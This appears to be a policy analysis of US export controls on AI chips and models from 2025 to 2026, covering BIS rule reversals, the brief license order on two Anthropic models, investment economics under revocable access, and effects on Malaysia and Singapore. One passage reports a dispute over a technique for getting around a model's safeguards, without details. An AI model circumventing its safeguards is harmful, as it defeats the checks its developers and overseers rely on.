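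Under the second reading, the dealer would have needed a license to sell the subsidiary a weaker controlled chip but not an H100, because BIS had left the less powerful chips in the old section. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that. Baker McKenzie favored the first reading, but only as what was "likely the case". BIS gave a further clue in January 2026, when it wrote in its H200 rule that it was maintaining a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But a presumption of denial only governs how BIS reviews an application, so it doesn't settle whether the dealer had to apply at all.

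On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement was still in force for these chips. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never applied to the earlier requirement.

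But the requirement had become stricter. Under its old section, it applied only if the seller knew that the buyer had a Chinese parent. Under the new one, the seller is liable even if it did not know, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. BIS was therefore enforcing the Diffusion Rule's stricter version of an old requirement.

BIS let legitimate data centers go on using chips they already had "until further notice", so they had no date to plan around. Sellers had to worry about past shipments. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* said "industry-wide confusion" may have led to accidental violations and suggested that companies review recent sales and consider reporting any problems to BIS. Nvidia, however, said it already knew of the requirement from a Commerce Department letter.

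BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. It could have acted much earlier, because it needed neither a proposal nor a comment period. It probably waited because the administration couldn't agree on a replacement. BIS also wanted to keep parts of the rule, such as the worldwide reach of its control over foreign-made chips. But it could have issued a short rule in 2025 that kept those parts and moved the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries back to its old section.

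### Other reversals

Nvidia designed the H20 for China so that it would stay under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, less than half the main threshold, but it moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which suits it to running finished models. Nvidia could sell it without a license until April 9, 2025, when the government privately told the company that it needed one. The public found out six days later from Nvidia's disclosure to investors. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July it announced that the government had assured it of licenses, and in August President Trump said the company would give the government 15 percent of the revenue. BIS did not publish a rule for any of these changes.

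The H200 decision was more formal. In January 2026, BIS published a rule that allowed case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A chip sent directly from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial, so Nvidia had to bring its chips to the United States first, where an independent laboratory had to test them.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. American approval was still in place, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026), so the halt was the company's decision and not another government reversal.

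The "affiliates rule" of September 30, 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by those on the list. If two Chinese companies on the list owned 30 percent and 25 percent of a server dealer in Penang, the dealer would face the same restrictions as its owners because their combined stake exceeds half. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule after six weeks. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) states that BIS did not consider the public comments it had received on the rule.

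The affiliates rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026. One day before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. As of early December 2026, the dealer in Penang can't tell whether its suppliers will need a license in six weeks, and the answer may depend on trade talks unrelated to its business.

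| Policy | What changed | How | Whose policy it reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Issued January 13, 2025; dropped May 13, 2025; formally rescinded November 19, 2026 | Press release, then interim final rule | Biden's |
| H20 sales to China, restricted | License required from April 9, 2025 | Private letter | Biden's |
| H20 sales to China, allowed again | Nvidia announces promised licenses in July 2025 | Licensing decisions | Trump's |
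| Affiliates rule | Issued September 30, 2025; suspended November 10, 2025, now until January 10, 2027 | Final rules | Trump's |
| H200 sales to China | Case-by-case review from January 15, 2026 | Final rule | Biden's |
| Draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule | Sent for review in February 2026; withdrawn March 13, 2026 | Withdrawal from review | Trump's |
| Two Anthropic models | License required from June 12, 2026; requirement lifted June 30 | Letter, then notice to the company | Trump's |
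| Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Generally free of licenses in practice until November 19, 2026, when BIS began requiring them | Interim final rule | Trump's |

### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the government used the same powers to restrict access to AI models. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

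The dispute was about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found with other public models. Rozenshtein reported that David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, described the technique as enabling a cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government did not publish its evidence.

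The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had cited a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict access by foreigners from any country. Fable's users get answers without seeing the model's weights, and BIS had long held that such remote use is not an export.

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, though Commerce had promised not to enforce it. The same essay expresses doubt that Commerce could have used the control, on the mistaken premise that BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025. The control would not have helped much anyway, because it covered the file of weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

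About two weeks later, Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos without a license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 and that Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, had sued the government on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

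Kessler defended the process at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review license applications. He also said AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

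### Reversals within one administration

Elections explain only part of this record. Of the eight reversals in the table, three changed policies that the Trump administration had inherited from Biden, and five changed its own, or four without the withdrawn draft, which never had legal force. The period includes only one change of president, so the count can't show how often new administrations reverse old ones. But it shows that buyers can't assume the rules will hold until the next election.

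The administration also reversed itself quickly. The Anthropic order lasted 18 days, the affiliates rule about six weeks, and the effective ban on H20 sales about three months. In the weeks before the Anthropic order, the White House delayed an executive order on AI and then issued a weaker version that ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios recounted in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

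The eight changes affected partner countries to different degrees, because the H20 and H200 decisions were about sales to China. The largest reversal for partner countries came between administrations, when BIS dropped quotas for more than a hundred of them. The other changes that directly affected their buyers happened within a single administration. A Malaysian company could have seen the US government abandon quotas in May 2025, consider requiring licenses worldwide in February 2026, drop that idea in March, cut off two American models in June, and require licenses for Malaysia in November.

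The Biden administration also changed its chip rules often, but mostly to tighten them. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls on China's computing power, despite the "fits and starts". Knowing the trend helps a seller decide whether to court Chinese customers, but it is much less useful to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, who needs to know whether the next rule will treat Malaysia as a customer or as a smuggling route.

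### The case for discretion

The government has good reason to want to act quickly, because buyers who know a restriction is coming can stockpile chips. In October 2023 BIS gave sellers 30 days to prepare for its tighter thresholds, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on Nvidia's most important chips applied immediately. If BIS had first taken public comment for a year, Chinese companies could have kept buying those chips during that time.

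Adversaries also adapt to the rules. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia made slightly modified chips for China that stayed within the limits, and Chinese developers bought them in large numbers until BIS changed the thresholds. If Congress had written the 2022 limits into a statute, closing that gap would have required another act of Congress, though even BIS took a year to do it. Technology changes as well. When BIS wrote its 2009 opinion on renting computing power, nobody was training large language models in rented data centers, and BIS cited rapid advances in cloud computing as a reason for its November 2026 rule.

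New information can matter just as much. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The administration was already considering such a rule before September, so the scandal can't have been the only cause. Still, a government that learns of a large diversion case should be able to respond within weeks. Some of its evidence may come from intelligence that it can't show to a court or the public.

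Discretion also gives the United States concessions to offer in negotiations. In the truce of late 2025, China suspended new restrictions on its exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule. The rule would have been much less useful in the negotiations if BIS had needed a year to withdraw it. But a control justified by national security then starts to look negotiable, and companies in third countries have to follow US-China talks to know which rules apply to them.

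These arguments support sudden restrictions better than sudden relaxations. Nobody needs to stockpile chips before a rule that will make them easier to buy. A comment period might delay sales that BIS wants to allow, but BIS could avoid the delay by relaxing the rule immediately and taking comments afterward, as it does with interim final rules.

BIS could have done that with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Export lawyers would very likely have noticed within weeks that the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries had moved, and BIS could have corrected the text that summer. Dealers had been selling chips under two different readings of the law by the time BIS issued its guidance a year later.

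## Why revocable access changes investment decisions

A company planning a data center in Malaysia or Brazil has to buy land, order transformers, contract for electricity and borrow money before the first chips arrive, and years before it can know what the American chip rules will be. The building may last fifteen years or more, but its owner replaces the chips every few years, and each purchase may need American permission. The rule in force when construction starts therefore covers only a small part of the project's life.

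Small risks add up over that long a period. Suppose the owner has to buy chips three times and faces a 10 percent chance of refusal each time. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent.

A refusal in the tenth year does less harm than one in the first, because by then the owner has earned back some of the cost. But a careful lender will ask about the risk of refusal before construction, even if BIS has never refused the borrower anything.

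### An illustrative data center

The figures in this example are invented. A site costs 100 to build. It is worth 150 if chips keep coming and 40 if they stop, and the chance of a stop is 30 percent. On average, building now gains the investor

0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 40 − 100 = 17.

If the only choice were between building now and never building, the investor should build. But the investor can also wait a year, see which rule applies, and build only if chips are flowing. The gain is then 50 with a probability of 70 percent. Discounted by 10 percent for the delay, that is worth

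0.7 × 50 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 32.

Waiting is worth almost twice as much as investing immediately, because it avoids spending 100 on a site worth 40. The difference of about 15 is the option value of waiting, which is what an investor gains by delaying a commitment until an uncertainty is resolved.

If *p* is the chance of a stop, building now is worth 50 − 110*p* and waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) ÷ 1.1. The two are equal when *p* is about 7 percent, and above that waiting is worth more. Building now would still make money on average until *p* reached about 45 percent, so between those figures the investor holds off on a profitable project that the rule in force allows.

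The example assumes that one year settles the question for good, that the site will cost the same next year, and that the investor cares only about the average result. It also assumes that no rival takes the customers during the wait, which is doubtful in a fast-growing industry. If a year's delay cut the value of a working site from 150 to less than about 127, building now would be better than waiting, even with a 30 percent chance of a stop.

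The threshold for waiting also depends on what the site would be worth without American chips. If the owner could install other chips or rent out the building, raising that value from 40 to 80, the threshold would rise from 7 percent to about 18 percent.

Lenders have more reason for caution than owners, because they share the loss but not the extra profit. A bank that lends 70 toward this site gets back at most 40 if chip deliveries stop. To break even on average, before ordinary interest, it must be repaid about 83 if they continue, or 18 percent more than it lent.

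### What the investor expects to learn

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if waiting would cost more than the expected loss from a mistake. The expected loss is the chance that the commitment proves to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the data center example, waiting costs about 3 on average and the expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the investor should wait.

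Good news hardly affects this comparison, because an investor who has waited can still take advantage of it. Bad news hurts only the investor who has already built. If the stranded site were worth 20 instead of 40, building now would gain only 11, but waiting would still be worth 32. *Trade Policy Uncertainty*, a research review by Handley and Limão (2022), calls this the bad news principle. It also credits the economists Dixit and Pindyck with the finding that uncertainty raises the return investors require before they commit. The increase can be large. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel found that it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

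But Bernanke added that uncertainty gives no reason to wait if nobody expects it to clear up soon. If the chance of a stop will still be 30 percent next year and the year after, the investor in the example gains nothing by waiting and should build now. The risk still reduces the project's worth to 17, from 50 with secure access. It also rules out some projects altogether, because sites worth between 100 and about 126 with a steady supply of chips would be profitable if access were certain but would lose money on average at this level of risk.

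Revocable access can therefore harm investment in two ways. A decision with a known date, such as the planned return of the affiliates rule on January 10, 2027, gives companies a reason to wait until then to invest. Much of that investment may only be delayed. In *Wait-and-see*, Stokey (2016) models a one-time tax change and finds that firms stop investing, then take up the shelved projects once they know the outcome. Standing power to change the rules at any time causes no such pause, but it makes every project that needs chips less valuable. That loss is harder to see because it includes data centers that companies never planned and so never announced.

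Most chip policy is somewhere in between, since investors learn something over a year but remain uncertain. Suppose that after a year the chance of a stop either falls to 10 percent or rises to 50 percent, with equal probability. Waiting is then worth about 18, only slightly more than the 17 from building now.

Uncertainty can also change what people build. Bernanke imagined a country that imports energy and faces an exporters' cartel that may or may not last. Investors can build plants that use a lot of energy or plants that save it. Either would make money, but investors build neither at first because they don't yet know which will be better. If the cartel lasts long enough, they commit to the energy-saving plants. A government deciding whether to design a data center around Nvidia's systems or another supplier's is in a similar position. If American restrictions last, it may eventually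 choose the other supplier, and it won't rebuild just because BIS relaxes the rules a year later.

### Buying early instead of waiting

The same risk can lead a different buyer to order early. Suppose a company already has a working data center and will need new chips next year. Buying them now would cost an extra 10 in interest and lost value as newer chips come out, and going without them would cost 50. Buying early is worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff is above 20 percent. At 30 percent, this company would order now, while the owner of an empty field would delay construction. Chip imports could then boom while new construction slowed.

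The best evidence on stockpiling comes from ordinary goods. In the 1990s the United States charged its normal low tariffs on Chinese goods, but this treatment had to be renewed every year and Congress could vote to end it. In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) found that imports rose before each decision and fell after renewal. Trade swung from peak to trough by 62 percent of the possible tariff change, although importers seem to have put the chance of losing the low tariffs at only about 3.2 percent a year. In an earlier working paper, they found more stockpiling of goods that were easier to store, and argued that the cost of stockpiling discouraged new companies from entering the market.

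Chips are easy to store but lose value quickly, so buyers probably wouldn't hold years of supply. They also rarely know the date of the next restriction. An importer in 1995 knew when the decision on China would come, but a data center operator in Johor may learn of a new license requirement on the day it takes effect. Buyers who can't time their purchases have to keep a reserve or order as much as they can whenever sales are open, which large companies can afford more easily than new ones.

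### Promises that are tempting to break

American officials could try to reassure investors by promising steady access. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why investors may not believe them. A government may sincerely want to encourage an investment, but its best policy may change once the investment exists. This is called the commitment problem. Patents are one of the paper's examples. The promise of a patent gives people a reason to work on an invention, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it freely. If inventors expected the government to allow that, they would invent less.

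In the data center example, the partner would accept American conditions costing up to 50 before it built, because it expects to gain 50 from the project. After it has spent the 100, it would accept conditions costing up to 110, because refusing would leave it with a site worth 40 instead of 150. If American officials then imposed conditions costing 60, the partner would agree and lose 10 on the whole project. A partner that expected this would not build, and the United States would lose both the sale and the concession.

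Kydland and Prescott stressed that discretion causes trouble even when policymakers are not "stupid or evil". Officials who do what is best at each moment have no reason to consider how investors' expectations of that behavior affected earlier decisions. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back from new sources of oil because they expected future price controls. They also pointed out that a change of administration alters expectations immediately, before the new officials have changed any policy.

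Partner governments may also break their commitments to the United States. A government may promise strict security to get its chips and then relax the checks once they have arrived. The power to stop later shipments is one of the few ways American officials can hold it to its word, so they would lose important leverage by giving up that power. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* applies the theory of irreversible investment to governments and finds that the case for keeping discretion is stronger when the value of being able to wait is properly counted, especially when uncertainty is high. A binding promise to supply chips for ten years is an irreversible investment, so officials who expect to learn more about diversion have good reason to delay making one.

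Threats can be as hard to believe as promises. Kydland and Prescott describe a government that would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain but will build levees if enough people do. People expect the levees, so they build there. A country that already hosts many American-owned data centers might also doubt that the United States would cut it off completely. The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule is consistent with that doubt, although BIS can still stop sales to the country's own firms.

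Concern for reputation reduces the commitment problem, because the United States deals with many countries and each watches how it treats the others. Breaking a promise to Qatar could make India less willing to rely on American promises. But officials may value a quick gain over a reputation that mostly benefits their successors.

### Dependence on a network

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, examine why some governments can put pressure on many others at once. Many international networks depend on a few central hubs, which businesses created because it was cheaper or more convenient to share them. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

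Advanced chips fit this description fairly well, since almost everyone relies on American designs and a small number of factories. Farrell and Newman note that the world oil market, by contrast, has too many sellers for any one government to control it in this way. For chips, the reporting that BIS requires from data centers works like a panopticon, and its license requirements work like a chokepoint. This chokepoint acts more slowly than the one in finance. A bank cut off from SWIFT loses the service at once, while a data center can keep using the chips it has, which gives a partner a few years to adapt.

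They argue that countries stay in a network only as long as the benefits exceed the costs. Their example of a country preparing to leave is China, which began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States decided to cut off the Chinese company ZTE. They think change would come faster if American allies decided that the United States was abusing its position, because allies are better able to build alternatives. For chips, this applies more to Europe or Japan than to Malaysia. A smaller country can split its purchases between suppliers or build less, but neither puts much pressure on American officials to reconsider.

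### What trade research has measured

Economists have tested these ideas on tariffs, where they can observe both the current rate and the rate that a reversal would bring. In *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty*, Handley and Limão studied Portugal's entry into the European Community in 1986. Portuguese exporters already paid low tariffs there and in Spain, but could have lost those rates. Tariffs would then have averaged 8 percent in the Community and 14 percent in Spain. The exporters' behavior before entry implied that they put the chance of losing the low rates at about one in three. Entry made the low rates secure, and many more firms began exporting. By the study's estimates, tariff cuts explain 20 percent of the predicted growth in the number of exporters and 30 percent of the predicted growth in the value of exports, and greater certainty explains most of the rest.

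China's case is similar. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the United States ended the yearly renewals. American tariffs on Chinese goods had averaged under 4 percent but could have risen to around 30 percent without renewal. Handley and Limão (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare*, estimated that removing this threat could explain 22 to 30 percent of China's exports to the United States after it joined. The effect could be this large even though importers put the risk at 3.2 percent a year, because over ten years that amounts to a 28 percent chance of at least one reversal, and a factory built for the American market has to last about that long.

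A threat can reduce trade even if nobody carries it out. In research that Handley and Limão review, Graziano and colleagues estimated that the prospect of Brexit lowered trade between Britain and the European Union by 11 to 20 percent. Some of the effect came before the referendum, and it appeared only in industries where exporters face large upfront costs. Extending a policy's term can increase trade even if the policy becomes no more generous. The European Union used to review its special tariffs for developing countries every three years. According to Borchert and Di Ubaldo, whose work Handley and Limão also cover, exports under the scheme rose by about 7 percent after the Union extended the period to ten years.

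Data centers also need a large commitment that the owner can't undo, so these effects should run in the same direction for them, though probably not be the same size. The loss from a reversal may be much greater for chips, because a tariff makes a sale less profitable while the refusal of a license prevents it. On the other hand, the profits from AI may be high enough to make waiting unusually expensive. Most of the tariff studies also concern exporters who fear losing customers, whereas Malaysia fears losing a supplier. The research on imported inputs is closer to Malaysia's situation. Handley and Limão report that a threat to one input also reduces the use of others, which for a data center could include cooling equipment and local engineers.

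Measurement is a bigger problem. Tariff researchers can compare thousands of products that faced different possible tariff increases on the same day. Chip policy affects a few dozen large buyers, many of them backed by governments, and there is no published schedule of what will happen if access ends. Policy also responds to what buyers do. If investment falls after BIS restricts a country because of smuggling, the restriction, the fear of more restrictions and the smuggling could all be responsible. Early figures may also understate the harm, because companies that have already paid to enter a market tend to stay for a while after conditions worsen.

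### A strict rule that lasts or a lenient one that may not

A partner country may be better off with a strict rule if it can count on it. Suppose a quota allows only half of the illustrative site but guarantees its chips. If half a site costs 50 and is worth 75, the partner gains 25 for certain. Under a lenient rule it could build the whole site, with these average gains:

| Chance that chips stop | Lenient rule, settled within a year | Lenient rule, never settled |
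|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.5 (build now) | 44.5 (build now) |
| 10% | 41 (wait) | 39 (build now) |
| 30% | 32 (wait) | 17 (build now) |
| 50% | 23 (wait) | 0 (don't build) |

The partner should prefer the quota whenever the lenient rule is worth less than 25. If the matter will be settled in a year, the partner can protect itself by waiting, so it should prefer the quota only if the chance of a stop is above 45 percent. If the lenient rule will always be open to reversal, the partner should prefer the quota if that chance is above about 23 percent.

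The size of the quota also matters. A hospital that needs 500 chips loses nothing under a limit of 1,700, so it should prefer the secure rule at almost any risk of a stop. A country that could build only a tenth of what it wanted would gain only 5 from the secure rule, so it should prefer the lenient one unless the risk of a stop was above 40 percent. The quota is also less attractive if half a site costs more than half as much as a full one, which it may, since it needs its own power connection. Banks would favor the quota more than these averages suggest.

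The AI Diffusion Rule was strict but did not offer this kind of certainty. Malaysia would have had to accept a limit without knowing how many chips it could buy in 2028, because the rule's quotas ran only through 2027.

Some countries have made concessions to make their trade access more secure. Peru and Colombia already had low American tariffs under a temporary program that required no tariff cuts in return. According to Handley and Limão, the two countries argued that stable access was important for investment in their export industries, and they replaced the program with trade agreements that bound both sides.

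## What happened in Southeast Asia and Brazil

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in Tier 2, with a quota of about 50,000 H100s each. BIS dropped the rule in May, and for the next 18 months local companies in all five countries could generally buy American AI chips without a license. Since November 19, 2026, they have needed one.

They had some warning. In the spring of 2025, a congressional committee investigating Nvidia recommended controls on shipments to countries with a "high risk of diversion", as The Diplomat (2025) reported. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licenses. The Star's *High-stakes chip war* (2026) predicted that this would affect Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which were competing to become the region's data center hub. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese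 owners could reasonably have thought that the guidance didn't apply to it. The February 2026 draft would have covered such a company, but the administration withdrew the draft within weeks.

### Malaysia's boom

Malaysia had the most at stake. In 2021 it approved 1.25 billion ringgit (RM) of data center investment, 0.4 percent of its total approved investment for the year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 percent of the total, according to Teoh. By the end of September, approvals for data centers and cloud computing that year had reached RM123.5 billion, about $30 billion, across 86 projects. That was 35.2 percent of all approved investment, as Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

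The share fell between June and September because the third quarter was weaker. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves

123.5 − 95.8 = RM27.7 billion

for July to September, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion in each of the two previous quarters. Other investment grew, so data centers made up only about 21 percent of that quarter's approvals. One or two very large projects can change a quarterly figure this much. Still, if this was the start of a slowdown, it came before both the November rule and the Megaspeed scandal. It also came just after the May guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, which may have discouraged some applicants.

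Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November, but only 55 were operating, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The approved projects could eventually draw up to 23,500 megawatts, about 17 times the 1,400 megawatts of capacity that Teoh reports. Most of the approved capacity was therefore still unbuilt, and lenders could still stop its construction.

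People in the industry estimate that about half of the 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market, though there is no official figure because operators don't have to disclose their users. Some of that half runs social media and online shopping, which may not need advanced AI chips, so the share of total capacity that both serves China and depends on such chips is probably less than half. But Chinese demand was central to the region's plans, and Chinese customers could use American chips there. As Wen (2026) wrote in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, part of Southeast Asia's appeal was that it offered to do business with both Washington and Beijing.

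Malaysia did little to restrict this trade. It requires no license to import AI chips. In July 2025, in response to allegations of smuggling, it introduced a permit rule that covers only American AI chips leaving the country, so a company in Hangzhou needs no permit to use a server in Johor over the internet.

### Malaysia in November 2026

On November 13, Teoh reported that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers. Banking executives expected delays of up to six months, until Washington clarified its policy. One, at a local investment bank, said that operators still had more demand than they could supply, but would have no computing power to offer if the chips could not enter the country. He added that no lender would lend to a company once the United States had started investigating it. These accounts come from a few unnamed bankers, and "half"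 could refer to the number of deals or their value.

Share prices fell too. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed. On November 17, the day after BIS released its rule, two smaller data center companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, were each down more than 19 percent at their lowest point, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Both may have recovered some of that loss by the close.

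On November 10, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. By November 18, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix and Johari was telling data center operators to comply with the American rule, according to the Reuters report *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026). He planned to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements, but first he had to ask American officials what they were, especially for licensing and services to third parties. He also wanted proof of any smuggling, including company names and shipping manifests.

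On November 24, after BIS had added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, Malaysia's investment authority was preparing to advise every operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Tan describes this as advice, which suggests operators could legally ignore it, but few will want to because they need American chips.

According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept a similar condition for Chinese or other foreign companies, because he wanted them to remain free to make chips in Malaysia for their own markets. He had told President Trump the same at a summit in Manila.

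Anwar was mostly talking about his condition on chips that factories in Malaysia send abroad, although the headline makes it sound as if he had agreed to the November rule. That rule requires a license for advanced chips that enter Malaysia or change hands there. He expressed concern about the restrictions on data centers but announced no measure against them. He has reason to be careful, because the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, and China was among the next largest, with about RM38 billion. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

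### What caused the pause in financing?

The order of events rules out the simplest explanation, that banks read the rule and stopped lending.

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | AI shares fall sharply |
| 8 | News breaks of the affair between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's former chief executive |
| 10–13 | YTL Power loses an eighth of its value |
| 13 | Bankers describe the pause in financing |
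| 16 | BIS releases the rule |
| 17 | MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fall |
| 19 | The rule takes effect |

But bankers already expected new American controls and said they were waiting for Washington. Their explanation fits well with the option value of waiting, since they expected an answer within six months and had not yet lent the money. American policy was therefore probably one cause of the pause, even though the rule itself came later.

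Banks had other reasons to stop lending. AI shares were falling worldwide, and The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5. Malaysian data centers already faced questions about financing and returns before the rule, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). The Megaspeed scandal also gave banks reason to worry that a data center's main tenant might stop paying rent, whatever BIS did. Nobody has published a list of the stalled deals, so outsiders can't tell how many banks stopped for each reason.

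Some of the damage came from the content of American policy, and some came from the fact that it changed. Suppose the United States had required licenses for Malaysia and restricted large Chinese customers since 2023, and never changed those rules. Johor would have attracted less Chinese business from the start, so that loss comes from the restriction itself. But banks would have had no new rule to wait for in November 2026, and fewer companies would have built data centers for customers they might now have to turn away, so those two problems come from the change.

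A person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He also said that some operators had signed for far more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price, and could afford the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might never have come into use under any American policy, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as a loss from the rule.

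The boom is evidence against the view that changeable rules kept investors away. Malaysia approved its RM95.8 billion in the same six months that the Commerce Department drafted and withdrew a worldwide license requirement. Demand for computing power may have outweighed the risk, or investors may have hurried to secure sites while sales were open. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, says investors there rushed to get a foothold and only later began to examine the risks. The figures can't show how much more investors would have spent if their access to chips had been secure.

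Lending over the next few months should help separate the causes. If the banks were mainly waiting for the rule, they should soon finance data centers for American companies, which are exempt from the country requirement. Projects for Chinese customers would stay frozen longer, at least until BIS begins deciding on their licenses. If projects for American companies also stay frozen, the fall in AI shares or doubts about returns would be a better explanation. So far the only evidence is a remark by Samuel Tan, who said in late November that capital had become "more selective" but had not fled. He thought lenders might turn away projects that rely mainly on Chinese demand or whose owners can't show how they will follow the American rules.

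### Singapore asks for "trusted access"

Singapore had worked hard to be an exception. The United States left it out of Tier 1 in January 2025 despite the two countries' close military and trade ties, as Siew (2025) pointed out in *US AI chip controls could force “neutral” countries like Singapore to tighten*. That May its deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, assured the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Singapore would act against companies that exploited their association with the country. By December it was the only Southeast Asian country to have signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on secure supply chains for AI. In Fortune (2025), Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, called it the kind of "trusted node" the United States was looking for. Eleven months later BIS put it on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

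Singapore's ministries said in a joint statement on November 17 that they were discussing with American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They did not attack the rule. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed on November 18 to follow up on such arrangements.

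Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the American government check how companies were using their chips. He added that it was not Singapore's job to enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would make sure companies operating in Singapore followed them. That distinction may be hard to maintain once American officials are inspecting servers with Singapore's help.

On December 1, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised this cooperation and said he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reported that he promised "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. The license requirement remained in place, however, and Singapore was still trying to find out how much the rule had disrupted supplies. On November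 27, Gan could not confirm reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping servers there.

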